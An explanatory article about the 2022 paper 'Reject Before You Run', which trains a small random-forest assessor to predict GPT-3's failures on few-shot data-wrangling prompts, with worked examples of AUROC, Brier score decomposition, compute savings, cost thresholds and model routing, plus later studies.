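# "Reject Before You Run": predicting a language model's failures before running it

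## What the 2022 paper asked, and the ideas it uses

"Reject before you run" is a method for predicting, before a large language model processes a prompt, whether the model is likely to get it wrong. A language model is a program that takes a text, the prompt, and estimates what text should follow it. Each answer takes computing time, even when it is wrong. The method therefore first gives each prompt to a much smaller model, the assessor, which is trained on the large model's past test results to estimate the probability that the large model will answer correctly. The user can then reject prompts that are unlikely to succeed without running the large model on them.

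*Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an external model that needs little compute, called an assessor, could predict GPT-3's failures before GPT-3 was run, given only the prompt and a short description of the language model. GPT-3 is a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2020. Its largest member, Davinci, has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The assessor largely succeeded on the one task studied. It was a random forest, a standard statistical classifier, and its predictions were nearly as good as those based on GPT-3's own confidence. It would have let a user skip about a fifth of the runs while losing few correct answers.

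The five authors, Lexin Zhou, Fernando Martínez-Plumed, José Hernández-Orallo, Cèsar Ferri and Wout Schellaert, all worked at the Valencian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Spain. They presented the paper in Vienna in July 2022, at the IJCAI-ECAI conference's workshop on AI Evaluation Beyond Metrics. Hernández-Orallo, Cheke and colleagues (2022) explain in *Preface for the IJCAI-22 Workshop on AI Evaluation Beyond Metrics (EBeM)* that the workshop was meant to challenge the habit of judging AI systems by average benchmark scores. At least two reviewers read each of the 16 submissions, and the committee accepted 13. Three of the paper's five authors also signed that preface, so the workshop was a friendly venue for their idea.

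The immediate motive was the cost of running large models. Zhou and colleagues give Davinci's price at the time as six cents per 750 words, and they cite an estimate of at least $87,000 a year for running GPT-3 in the cloud. They grant that computing gets cheaper quickly, but they expected larger models to keep replacing smaller ones and people to use them for billions of routine operations.

### The task: tidying data from a few examples

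Data wrangling means getting messy data into a consistent format. Suppose a spreadsheet has a column of dates typed like 290386, and a user wants them in the form 29-03-86. The user writes a prompt with one worked example, the input 290386 and the output 29-03-86, followed by a new input, 250374, with the output left blank. The language model should continue the text with 25-03-74. *Can language models automate data wrangling?*, a 2021 workshop paper by Jaimovitch-López, Ferri and colleagues, used exactly this prompt. It shares three authors with the 2022 paper.

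This way of instructing a model is called few-shot prompting. The model is given only worked examples in the prompt, called "shots", without being retrained or told the rule. The date prompt above is a 1-shot prompt.

Adding hyphens is easy, but a single example often isn't enough to determine the rule. For example, the day can come first, second or third in a date. Even with four examples, Davinci made quite different kinds of mistakes in tests by Jaimovitch-López and colleagues. It gave 08 as the day in 25-08-85 and 26:20 as the time five hours after 21:20. When it only had to delete the hyphens from a phone number, it swapped the last two digits.

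Some of these failures were closely tied to the type of task. The tests covered seven domains (dates, emails, free text, names, phone numbers, times and units), and GPT-3 did best on emails and worst on units. On two of the four unit-conversion tasks, none of GPT-3's four sizes got any item right, whether the prompt contained one example or four. On one task that required copying the text between two symbols, every size got every item right. The samples are small, with only six items per task, but an assessor could learn this kind of pattern.

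Zhou and colleagues report that Davinci was 56% accurate with one example, 68% with four and almost 90% with ten. The 2021 paper gives a lower average for one example, about 50%. In the journal version of that study, Jaimovitch-López, Ferri and colleagues (2022) found a sharp jump from no examples to one, then slower gains that levelled off at around nine. This spread made the task useful for studying failure. If a model is almost always right or almost always wrong, anyone can predict its results without looking at the prompt. Davinci often succeeded and often failed, and both the kind of task and the number of examples affected its accuracy.

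An output counts as correct only if it matches the target string exactly, so no human has to judge the answers. But a "failure" sometimes reflects a mistake in the answer key. In the 2021 tests, Davinci answered "31st" for 31/03/75 and was marked wrong because the key had "31th". An assessor trained on such records learns to predict mismatches with the key, whether or not a person would call the answer wrong.

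The wrangling problems are also part of BIG-bench, a large collaborative collection of tests for language models, so Zhou and colleagues had results from Google's models as well as OpenAI's. Their study does not test BIG-bench as a whole, which contains many other tasks.

### Rejecting after the run, and before it

There is an older way to deal with a model that is right only some of the time. A language model assigns a probability to the text it produces. Write x for the prompt and ŷ for the output; the probability is then p(ŷ | x). The ordinary reject option treats this number as the model's confidence that it is correct, and discards the answer whenever

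$$p(\hat{y} \mid x) < t$$

for some threshold t. The user picks t to suit the job. Someone who wants every accepted answer to have at least an 80% chance of being right would set t at 0.8, and would usually pass the rejected cases to a person.

For this to work, the probabilities have to match how often the answers are correct, so that about 80% of the answers with a probability of 0.8 are correct. Statisticians call such probabilities well calibrated. A language model's probabilities may not be, since p(ŷ | x) estimates how likely one text is to follow another, and a likely continuation can be false. Zhou and colleagues note that language models are generally not well calibrated, although GPT-3 did relatively well on data wrangling.

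Better calibration would not solve the other problem, which is that the model has to run before p(ŷ | x) is available. If the rule then rejects the answer, a person has to convert the date by hand, and the computation was wasted.

An anticipative reject option decides whether to reject a prompt before the large model runs. A separate model, the assessor, estimates from the prompt how likely the large model is to succeed, and the reject option compares this estimate with the threshold. Rejecting a prompt then takes only the assessor's running time, which can be tiny. The drawback is that the assessor has neither the large model's answer nor the probability the large model assigned to it. The method therefore depends on how well the large model's success can be predicted from the prompt alone.

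A small model can predict whether another model will succeed at a task that the small model cannot do itself, because predicting success is a different problem from the task and often an easier one. For example, a predictor can learn that GPT-3 usually gets conversions from decigrams to milligrams wrong without being able to do them itself. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which sets out a research programme for anticipating how AI systems will perform, separates the "base" problem that a system solves from the "alt" problem of predicting how well it will do. One of its examples is data wrangling with a reject rule.

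### The assessor proposal

*Training on the Test Set* (Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, 2022), by three of the same authors, introduced the general idea of assessors. It was a "Blue Sky" paper, a format for forward-looking ideas, at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The title plays on a well-known mistake in machine learning, training a model on the test questions, which invalidates its test. An assessor is a second model that trains on the first model's test results, and the first model learns nothing from them.

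An assessor estimates

$$\hat{p}(r \mid \pi, \mu)$$

where π is a profile of the system, μ is the instance (one concrete input) and r is the result. The hat marks an estimate. Its training data are records of past tests, each a triple ⟨π, μ, r⟩. In the date example, π could be "GPT-3 Davinci, 175 billion parameters", μ the prompt that ends with 250374, and r would be 1 if the output was 25-03-74 and 0 otherwise. After training on many such records, the assessor takes a new prompt and returns p̂(r = 1 | π, μ), the estimated probability of a correct answer.

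Because the profile is one of the inputs, a single assessor can learn from many systems and compare them on the same prompt. An assessor can also predict results other than correctness. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) gives the example of predicting whether a particular journey in a self-driving car will be safe.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wanted every deployed AI system to come with its own assessor. They argue that many problems with AI stem less from its limitations than from our poor assessment of how it behaves. Tests usually end in an average, but a user can't use an average to predict how the system will handle the next problem or to judge how uncertain that prediction is. The individual results would help with both, but averaging discards them.

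*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six self-driving systems that all have the same average performance, 62.5%. The results of one depend mainly on how winding the road is, and those of another mainly on fog, so a passenger who knows the route and the weather has a fair idea of what to expect from either. For two of the others, any pattern is much harder to find. The choice of car therefore matters a good deal to the passenger, even though the average is the same.

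Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give two reasons for using a separate assessor rather than having each system estimate its own chances of success. First, a system may produce no estimate of the quality that matters. A language model's probabilities for the next word, even good ones, do not predict whether its reply will be toxic. Second, an assessor is separate from the system, so an outside auditor can build one. The auditor needs access to test results, and those results have to resemble the cases that users will bring. An assessor trained only on dates and phone numbers has little basis for judging a legal question.

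### How to score a predictor of success

It is hard to judge a probability estimate from one outcome, because a prompt with a 70% chance of success will sometimes fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore score their assessor over many prompts, using AUROC and the Brier score, and they split the Brier score into two parts.

The table shows three imaginary assessors' predictions for four invented prompts. The language model gets A, B and C right and D wrong. One assessor uses two levels of confidence, another gives every prompt the same probability, and the third ranks the prompts correctly but gives them probabilities that are far too low.

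| | Model's answer | Two-level assessor | Flat assessor | Low assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | right | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Prompt B | right | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Prompt C | right | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Prompt D | wrong | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.150 | 0.188 | 0.706 |
| **Calibration loss** | | 0.025 | 0 | 0.706 |
| **Refinement loss** | | 0.125 | 0.188 | 0 |

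AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. The example has three pairs of a success and a failure: A with D, B with D, and C with D. The two-level assessor orders the first two correctly and ties on the third, so its AUROC is 2.5/3, or 0.83. Random scoring would average 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

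The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A lower score is better. For the two-level assessor it is (0.1² + 0.1² + 0.7² + 0.3²)/4 = 0.15.

To split the score, group the prompts that received the same prediction. Let group k contain n_k of the N prompts, with prediction p_k and an observed success rate of o_k. Then

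$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,o_k(1 - o_k)}_{\text{refinement loss}}$$

Calibration loss is the error from probabilities that do not match observed frequencies. The two-level assessor gave A and B 0.9 when both succeeded, and gave C and D 0.3 when half succeeded, so it was off by 0.1 and 0.2. That comes to 0.025. Refinement loss is the error from putting successes and failures in the same group. Here it comes entirely from C and D, and it is 0.125. (In a real test, predictions rarely coincide exactly. One then groups predictions that lie close together, and the two parts add up only approximately.)

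The split matters because the first part, calibration loss, is much easier to repair. Changing every 0.9 to 1.0 and every 0.3 to 0.5 removes it and keeps the prompts in the same order. Relabelling scores this way cannot separate C from D, because the assessor needs better information about the prompts to do that.

The other two columns show why one measure is not enough. The flat assessor is perfectly calibrated, since three of the four answers are right, but it gives every prompt the same score, so it can't help choose which one to reject. The low assessor has a perfect AUROC, but a rule that rejects every prompt scored below 0.05 would discard all three correct answers. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which also uses assessors, likewise pairs AUROC with a separate measure of calibration.

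The Brier score also depends heavily on how often the language model succeeds. If the model is right 60% of the time, an assessor that always answers 0.6 scores 0.24. If the model is right 2% of the time, an assessor that always answers 0.02 scores about 0.02, which looks very good but requires no skill.

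## How the assessor was built and how well it predicted

Zhou and colleagues trained their assessor on results from two earlier evaluations of the same wrangling problems. The first, by Jaimovitch-López and colleagues, supplied 146,000 records from four sizes of GPT-3: Ada (350 million parameters), Babbage (1.3 billion), Curie (6.7 billion) and Davinci (175 billion). Its prompts contained zero to ten worked examples. The second, BIG-bench, supplied 86,000 records from 22 of Google's BIG-G models, which range from 2 million to 128 billion parameters, with zero to three examples per prompt. Twelve of the BIG-G models are "dense", meaning they use all their parameters to process every piece of text, and the other ten are "sparse", meaning they use only some of them.

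Each record lists the model, the number of shots, the prompt and a score, which is 1 if the output matched the target string exactly and 0 otherwise. Both evaluations ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token, so the scores were almost free of randomness.

The 232,000 records come from far fewer problems, because the same problems recur with different models and numbers of shots. Zhou and colleagues count 119 wrangling tasks in the seven domains. Jaimovitch-López and colleagues count 117, with 32 problems per task, or 3,744 problems in all. The 146,000 GPT-3 records cover 44 combinations of four models and eleven shot counts, or roughly 3,300 problems per combination.

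### Keeping a problem out of both sets

An assessor needs to be tested on records that it did not train on. The repetition makes it unsafe to choose those records at random. The table shows what can happen with two dates, using invented assignments.

| Problem | Model and prompt | Splitting records at random | Splitting problems at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250374 | Ada, 1-shot | training | training |
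| 250374 | Curie, 4-shot | training | training |
| 250374 | Davinci, 4-shot | test | training |
| 110790 | Ada, 1-shot | test | test |
| 110790 | Davinci, 4-shot | training | test |

If the records are split at random, the assessor has to predict Davinci's result on 250374 after training on Curie's result for the same date. Language models tend to succeed and fail on the same problems, so the assessor could score well by repeating Curie's result, without learning anything useful about a new date.

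Zhou and colleagues therefore put all the records for a given problem, across every model and shot count, in either the training set or the test set. This gave 194,000 training records and 38,000 test records.

A later study of BIG-bench suggests that this precaution matters. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) predicted models' average scores on whole tasks and described a random split of the data as relatively easy. If the training data include a model's 1-shot and 3-shot scores on a task, its 2-shot score is not hard to guess.

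The data was split by problem, so the training and test sets contain different problems from the same tasks. The GPT-3 part of the test set has 24,604 records. If these are spread evenly, they cover about 560 distinct problems, or around five per task, and the training set has more than twenty other problems from each of those tasks. The assessor was therefore tested on new dates and phone numbers, but it had trained on many results from the same kind of conversion.

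### What goes into a prediction

The assessor takes a row of numbers as input, not the text of the prompt. A short program can extract these numbers without running the language model.

The assessor's inputs include the model's identity, family and number of parameters, whether it is dense or sparse, and the number of shots. The rest are 54 yes-or-no metafeatures for each text in the prompt, such as whether the text contains a dot, contains an @ sign or starts with a digit.

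In the 1-shot date prompt from earlier, the example is 290386 → 29-03-86 and the new input is 250374. The example's input and output both have digits and start with one, but only the output has punctuation. Together these values are a clue that the task is to add separators to a number. The new input has the same values as the example's input.

A prompt with n examples contains n inputs, n outputs and one new input, so it has

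$$54 \times (2n + 1)$$

metafeatures. That is 162 for one shot, 5 × 54 = 270 for two shots and 1,134 for ten.

These features capture the format of a text much better than its content. For example, 250374 and 110790 are identical on the properties just listed, so the assessor can't tell them apart even if Davinci converts one correctly and gets the other wrong. The metafeatures are also specific to data wrangling, which Zhou and colleagues list as a limitation.

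The assessor is a random forest, a collection of decision trees. A decision tree uses a series of questions, such as "Does the new input contain an @ sign?" or "Does the model have more than 5 billion parameters?", to sort records into small groups of similar ones. Its prediction depends on how often the language model succeeded in the matching group. Each tree trains on a different random sample of the records, and the forest combines the trees' predictions into one probability. A single tree easily picks up accidental patterns in its data, and combining many trees reduces much of their effect.

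Zhou and colleagues used 100 trees. The feature used at each split came from a random half of the features, and splitting stopped once a group was down to about five records. They chose these settings after trying several on a validation set taken from the training data. Each tree had about 20,000 nodes, and one prediction took around 1,450 comparisons, which is negligible next to a pass through Davinci's 175 billion parameters.

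### Results on GPT-3

Zhou and colleagues trained one assessor on the GPT-3 and BIG-G records together and used it for all the predictions. They compared it with GPT-3's self-assessment, the probability that GPT-3 assigned to its own output.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, assessor | AUROC, self-assessment | Brier score, assessor | Brier score, self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 52.4% | 0.901 | 0.908 | 0.144 | 0.122 |
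| Babbage | 58.0% | 0.914 | 0.920 | 0.141 | 0.116 |
| Curie | 62.5% | 0.918 | 0.934 | 0.130 | 0.108 |
| Davinci | 68.9% | 0.917 | 0.944 | 0.125 | 0.096 |
| All four pooled | 60.4% | 0.916 | 0.929 | 0.135 | 0.110 |

The accuracies are averages over all shot counts. The assessor's pooled Brier score of 0.135 is far below the 0.24 from always predicting 60%. Its pooled AUROC of 0.916 is also strong, given that its input does not include the wording of the prompt.

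Self-assessment predicted better than the assessor for every model, though. Its AUROC rose steadily with model size, from 0.908 to 0.944, while the assessor's levelled off at about 0.917. The gap was largest for Davinci, where prediction matters most because that model is the most expensive to run. Given one of Davinci's successes and one of its failures, the assessor ranked them in the wrong order about 8% of the time, against less than 6% for self-assessment.

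### Was it well calibrated?

Zhou and colleagues describe the assessor's predictions as "well-calibrated and unbiased" and comparable to self-assessment. The AUROC figures support the claim that it ranked prompts about as well as self-assessment did, but the evidence for its calibration is weaker.

| | Calibration loss, assessor | Calibration loss, self-assessment | Refinement loss, assessor | Refinement loss, self-assessment |
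|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.033 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 0.117 |
| Davinci | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.099 | 0.087 |
| All four pooled | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 0.105 |

The assessor's pooled calibration loss is almost five times that of GPT-3's self-assessment. Calibration loss is a mean of squared gaps, so its square root gives a rough typical error, about 15 percentage points for the assessor's probabilities and 7 for GPT-3's. An error of 15 points matters to someone who wants to reject every prompt with less than an 80% chance of success.

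Random forests can do better than this. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a forest with different input features had an average calibration error of about one percentage point. (That is an average gap on other tests, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.)

Zhou and colleagues point out that much of the difference in Brier score comes from calibration. They suggest correcting the calibration afterwards with a method such as isotonic regression, but did not try it. Isotonic regression replaces the assessor's scores with success rates observed on spare records, while ensuring that a higher score never gets a lower probability.

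Removing all the calibration loss would lower the assessor's pooled Brier score to about 0.11, level with self-assessment's current score. For Ada, the assessor might then do better than self-assessment, because its refinement loss is already lower.

For Davinci only about half of the gap is calibration loss. The rest is refinement loss, 0.099 against 0.087, which recalibration would not remove. (The two losses don't add up exactly to the published Brier scores, so "about half" is as precise as this can get.)

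### The BIG-G models

The assessor did somewhat worse on Google's models. Its pooled AUROC was 0.894 for the sparse models and 0.884 for the dense ones. For individual models with at least a billion parameters, AUROC ranged from 0.834 to 0.885 and the Brier score from 0.139 to 0.173. The paper does not compare the assessor with self-assessment on these models, because the BIG-bench logs do not include the probabilities the models assigned to their outputs.

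Zhou and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference. GPT-3 may be more predictable, or the assessor may have fitted GPT-3 better because it had more GPT-3 records to learn from. If the second reason is right, giving extra weight to records from the model of interest could help.

The Brier scores for the smallest models make the assessor's predictions look much better than they were. The assessor scored 0.022 on the sparse model with 16 million parameters, far below its 0.125 on Davinci, but a low Brier score is easy to get for a model that is right only 5% of the time. Its AUROC on the same sparse model was 0.636, not much better than chance.

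AUROC can also mislead when successes are this rare. Both 2-million-parameter models have an AUROC of 0.919, which is higher than Davinci's. Each BIG-G model has only about 600 test records, and these two were right less than 2% of the time, so each figure is probably based on only a few correct answers. Zhou and colleagues advise caution with the smallest models.

### How much does the number of examples explain?

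All these scores pool prompts with different numbers of shots, and GPT-3's accuracy depends heavily on that number. With zero shots, the prompt contains only the new input, such as 250374, and doesn't show whether the user wants hyphens, the day or the name of the month. GPT-3 will nearly always fail on such prompts, and an assessor can predict that without having learned anything about dates.

A hypothetical case shows how much this can inflate AUROC. Suppose that half of the prompts have no examples and always fail, and the other half have ten examples and succeed 90% of the time. A predictor that only counts the examples gets an AUROC of 0.95. But it gives every ten-shot prompt the same score, so its AUROC on those prompts is 0.5, and it would not help someone who always writes prompts with ten examples.

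Zhou and colleagues report no baseline of this kind, but their figures allow an estimate. Imagine a predictor that gives each prompt the average success rate for its number of shots. It has no calibration loss, and if every shot count has equally many prompts, its Brier score is

$$\bar{o}\,(1 - \bar{o}) - \mathrm{Var}(o_k)$$

where o_k is the success rate with k shots and ō is the average of these rates. For Davinci the average is 0.689 and the published standard deviation across shot counts is 0.253. This gives 0.214 − 0.064 = 0.150. (It is 0.156 if they calculated the standard deviation with n − 1 instead of n.)

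For Davinci, always predicting the average gives a Brier score of 0.214, predicting from the number of examples in the prompt gives about 0.15, and the full assessor gives 0.125. A table with eleven entries therefore achieves most of the improvement. For the largest BIG-G model, the same calculation gives the table a score between 0.12 and 0.15, while the assessor scored 0.164, so the table might have beaten it. These estimates are rough because they assume that the test prompts resemble the whole collection, but they are still a reason to want separate AUROC and Brier scores for each number of examples, which the paper does not give.

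A better simple baseline would also use the domain, since GPT-3 did much better on emails than on units. Work by Ye and colleagues suggests that such a baseline could be hard to beat. Their best predictor used only the model's family and size, the task and the number of shots, and nothing about individual prompts. It explained over 95% of the variation in average scores on a random split, and still explained 86% when they withheld every record that paired certain model families with certain tasks. Predicting an average is easier than predicting a single answer, so this doesn't prove that the metafeatures were unnecessary. But without a baseline that uses the domain, it is hard to know how much they contributed.

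### What the feature-removal test found

Zhou and colleagues tested some of the features by training ten versions of the assessor with different combinations of them. Model size mattered most. Versions that had either the model's identity or its number of parameters reached an AUROC of 0.909 to 0.917 and a Brier score of 0.126 to 0.130. Without either, AUROC fell to between 0.865 and 0.869, and the Brier score rose to about 0.17. Having both was hardly better than having one, presumably because a model's identity mainly indicates its size.

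The other features made little difference. The explicit number of shots added little because prompts with more examples have more metafeatures filled in, so the assessor can work out the number anyway. Removing the count therefore doesn't show how well the assessor would do without that information. Zhou and colleagues suspect that family and sparsity added little because the models largely solve the same problems.

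All ten versions kept the 54 metafeatures, so the test cannot show whether metafeatures improve the predictions, though they may well do so. Even so, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, which shares several authors with the 2022 paper, later cited the test as evidence that they can.

### New tasks and new models

All 26 language models appear in both the training and test records, and the split did not hold out any whole task or domain. The results therefore apply to a user who already has many test results for the same model on the same kinds of conversion. That is realistic for a company that reformats the same sort of spreadsheet every week.

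It is less realistic for someone who has just switched to a new model. The assessor could take the new model's number of parameters as input, but Zhou and colleagues did not test whether it would then predict well. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) addresses this case by first running the new model on a small set of reference prompts and giving those results to the assessor. A new kind of task is harder still for the 2022 design, because the same metafeatures can go with an easy conversion or a difficult one. For example, the new input "12.20 dg" looks the same whether the task is to shorten it to "12.20", which only requires copying, or to convert it to milligrams, which requires arithmetic.

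## Using the predictions to reject prompts, and when that pays

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the reject option by rejecting every GPT-3 prompt in the test set that the assessor gives less than a 1% chance of success, then comparing those decisions with GPT-3's results.

| | GPT-3 wrong | GPT-3 right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected (under 1%) | 5,114 | 226 | 5,340 |
| Accepted (1% or more) | 6,004 | 13,481 | 19,485 |
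| Total | 11,118 | 13,707 | 24,825 |

The rule rejects 5,114 of the 11,118 prompts GPT-3 fails on (46%) and 226 of the 13,707 it answers correctly (1.6%). GPT-3 is right on 55% of all prompts (13,707 of 24,825) and 69% of the accepted ones (13,481 of 19,485).

The four counts add up to 24,825, but Zhou and colleagues report 24,604 GPT-3 test records and do not explain the difference of 221. Their text also gives the number of rejections as 5,340, so the mistake is probably in the row of accepted prompts. Correcting it there would change these percentages by less than one point.

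A user could avoid some failures without an assessor by never sending prompts without examples, which nearly always fail. If all eleven shot counts are equally common in the test set, about 2,240 of its prompts have no examples, so this rule would avoid at most 20% of the failures. The assessor avoided 46%, and at least 3,100 of the prompts it rejected had one or more examples. So it had learned to do more than reject prompts without examples, but we can't tell from the counts whether it had learned which conversions are hard or just which models are weak.

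### What a 1% threshold leaves in

If the assessor's probabilities were accurate, fewer than 1% of the rejected prompts, or at most 53, would have succeeded. In fact, 226 did (4.2%). The assessor underestimated these prompts' chances of success, which fits its calibration loss. This may be partly because a forest's scores are coarse. If each of the 100 trees casts one vote, a score below 1% means only that no tree voted for success.

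The accepted prompts are a bigger problem for anyone who needs reliable answers, because 31% of them still fail. A 1% threshold rejects only prompts that look almost certain to fail, so a prompt with an estimated 5% chance of success still goes to GPT-3. A higher threshold would prevent more failures but also reject more prompts that GPT-3 would answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues give counts only for the 1% threshold, so readers can't work out how many correct answers would be lost for each failure avoided.

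### How much computation it saves

Zhou and colleagues estimate that rejecting prompts saves roughly 21.7% of the total compute. That figure is the share of runs avoided, 5,340 out of 24,604. It equals the share of compute saved only if the rejected runs would have used as much compute as the average run, and there are two reasons to expect that they would have used less.

The published counts pool four models of very different sizes. Davinci has 500 times as many parameters as Ada. Suppose that a run's compute is proportional to the model's parameter count, and that each model accounts for a quarter of the test prompts. Davinci then uses about 95% of the compute. Rejecting prompts would save 0.2% of the compute if all the rejected prompts were Ada's and 83% if they were all Davinci's, and the published counts are compatible with either. If each model's share of the rejections matched its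 share of the failures, the saving would be about 17%.

The other reason is that prompts with few examples, which fail more often, are also shorter. In the tests by Jaimovitch-López and colleagues, Ada got 24% right with one example, while Davinci got 68% right with four. A zero-shot prompt and its answer contain two short texts, while a ten-shot prompt and its answer contain 22. With equal numbers of prompts at each shot count from zero to ten, zero-shot prompts would make up 9% of the runs but only about 1.5% of the text. OpenAI charged by the amount of text, so skipping them saves very little money.

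The true saving is therefore probably below 21.7%. A user who runs only Davinci would need the counts for Davinci alone, which the paper does not give.

### When rejecting a prompt pays

Zhou and colleagues write that the decision to run a model should depend on the value of a correct result, the cost of a run and the estimated chance of success. They do not give a formula, but it is easy to derive one. Let v be the value of a right answer, for example the time it saves someone who would otherwise do the conversion by hand. Let w be the cost of a wrong answer, such as the time needed to find and repair it, and let c be the cost of one run. If the chance of success is p, running the model is worth on average

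$$p\,v - (1 - p)\,w - c$$

Not running it is worth 0. The user should therefore run the model only if

$$p > \frac{c + w}{v + w}$$

If wrong answers are harmless (w = 0), the threshold is c/v, so a threshold of 1% suits someone for whom a run costs 1% of what a right answer is worth. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, and runs are almost free, the threshold is about 80%.

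This rule relies on accurate probabilities, and the assessor's were too low for the rejected prompts. The counts show what the 1% threshold would actually have gained, compared with running everything:

$$5{,}340\,c + 5{,}114\,w - 226\,v$$

With w = 0, rejecting these prompts gives a net gain only if c is more than 226/5,340 of v, or 4.2%. A user with c = 0.01v, for whom 1% is the right threshold in theory, would have lost by using it, because the rejections save about 53v in running costs but give up 226v in correct answers.

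The next table keeps c at 0.01v and varies the cost of a wrong answer. All the values are in units of v.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Ideal threshold | Value if everything runs | Value with the 1% rule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 13,459 | 13,286 | −173 |
| 0.05v | 5.7% | 12,903 | 12,986 | +83 |
| 0.5v | 34% | 7,900 | 10,284 | +2,384 |
| v | 50.5% | 2,341 | 7,282 | +4,941 |

In the second row, the rule gains 83v, an improvement of 0.6%. The gains in the lower rows are large, but they come from avoiding wrong answers, since the rule saves 53v on runs in every row.

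The ordinary reject option, applied after the run, also avoids wrong answers. It is probably the better choice when errors do a lot of harm and runs cost little, since GPT-3's self-assessment was a better predictor than the assessor. Rejecting before the run is most clearly better when a run costs a sizeable fraction of what a right answer is worth.

Reformatting a date with GPT-3 may not have met that condition, even at 2022 prices. Suppose a prompt and its answer total 20 words. At six cents per 750 words, running Davinci would cost 0.16 cents. If a person paid $18 an hour needs ten seconds to reformat the date, a right answer is worth 5 cents, so c is about 3% of v. This is below 4.2%, so if errors were harmless, this user should have run every prompt.

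### Choosing among several models

The same calculation works for routing, which means choosing among several models for each prompt. An assessor estimates p for each model, and the user picks the model with the highest pv − (1 − p)w − c, or rejects the prompt if the result is negative for all of them.

Suppose a right answer is worth 10 cents and a wrong one does no harm. A small model costs 0.1 cents per run and a large one costs 2 cents.

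| | Chance of success, small | Chance of success, large | Net value, small | Net value, large | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt | 90% | 95% | 8.9 cents | 7.5 cents | small model |
| Harder prompt | 20% | 90% | 1.9 cents | 7.0 cents | large model |
| Hopeless prompt | 0.5% | 10% | −0.05 cents | −1.0 cents | reject |

The large model has the better chance on all three prompts, but it is worth its price on only one.

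Milios and Pal (2026), in *Scout Before You Route*, tested a version of this rule with w = 0 and no option to reject, so one of the models always answers. Their predictor uses a small language model, the "scout", which processes the prompt but generates no text. Linear formulas use the scout's internal activity to estimate each candidate model's chance of success and the length of its answer.

They predict length because the candidates are reasoning models, which write long workings before they answer, and users pay for that text. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, a single model's 90th-percentile output was 11 to 121 times as long as its 10th-percentile output. This makes the cost c as uncertain as p. The cost hardly varied with GPT-3 and dates, since the answer is always a few characters.

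The router chose among three models, two of which could run at two levels of reasoning effort, giving five options in total. On LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 89% of the problems when it handled all of them. The router reached nine tenths of that accuracy at 49% of the cost. When Milios and Pal kept the same success predictions but assumed a typical answer length for each model, the cost rose to 69%, so much of the saving came from predicting c.

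A router should also do better than picking models at random in fixed proportions, which can trade accuracy for cost without any predictions. At equal accuracy, Milios and Pal's router cost 15% to 47% less than such a mix on six of their nine datasets and only tied with it on the other three. The router also needed a cheap model that could solve many of the problems. On LiveCodeBench, predicting answer lengths saved 28% compared with assuming typical lengths, but only 6.5% after Milios and Pal removed the cheapest option. Routing did not raise accuracy either. On seven datasets, the router's most accurate setting scored 0.2 to 2.7 points below the best single model.

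Some savings credited to routing need no prediction for individual prompts. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that matched the strongest option's 92% accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, at about 70% lower cost. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, the router settled on a small mathematics model that scored 94.5% for $0.34, compared with 94.4% for $2.40 with the strongest option. A user who compared average scores and prices would have made the same choice.

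### How a 2026 article reuses the example

The version of *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2026 repeats the data-wrangling results for the 1% threshold, including the rise in accuracy from 55.2% to 69.2%. It also turns the example into a routing problem, in which a data science team has four language models with different costs and wants the cheapest one that will get each case right. If the team expects none of them to succeed, it rejects the task. The article cites the 2022 paper for the details of this example.

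Zhou and colleagues mention routing, or choosing a model for each prompt, as a possible use of assessors, but they did not test it. They could have simulated it with their records, because the test set contains results from all four sizes of GPT-3 on the same problems. This would have shown how often Ada or Babbage could replace Davinci. Those replacements might have saved more than rejecting prompts did.

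## Whether the method works on other tasks and newer models

The 2022 assessor's metafeatures, such as whether a text contains an @ sign, are little help in predicting whether a model can answer a question about contract law. Later studies kept the basic design but described the prompt differently.

### Exam questions

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), which shares four of the 2022 paper's five authors, tested assessors on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as law, physics and economics. The data included the results of 41 language models on 11,383 questions. For 38 of the models, it also included results on 5,761 problems from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks.

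Most of their assessors used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar numbers for texts with similar content. They tried three kinds of embedding and a simpler method based on short sequences in the text. They combined each of these four with three standard classifiers, which gave 12 assessors for each language model, or 492 pairs of a model and an assessor.

Most pairs did about as well as guessing. A few did noticeably better, with an AUROC near 0.7, and no description of the text was consistently the best. The results were similar on Winkler's score, which adjusts the Brier score for how often the language model succeeds. An assessor that always predicts the model's average success rate scores 0, a perfect one scores 1, and the best assessors scored about 0.15.

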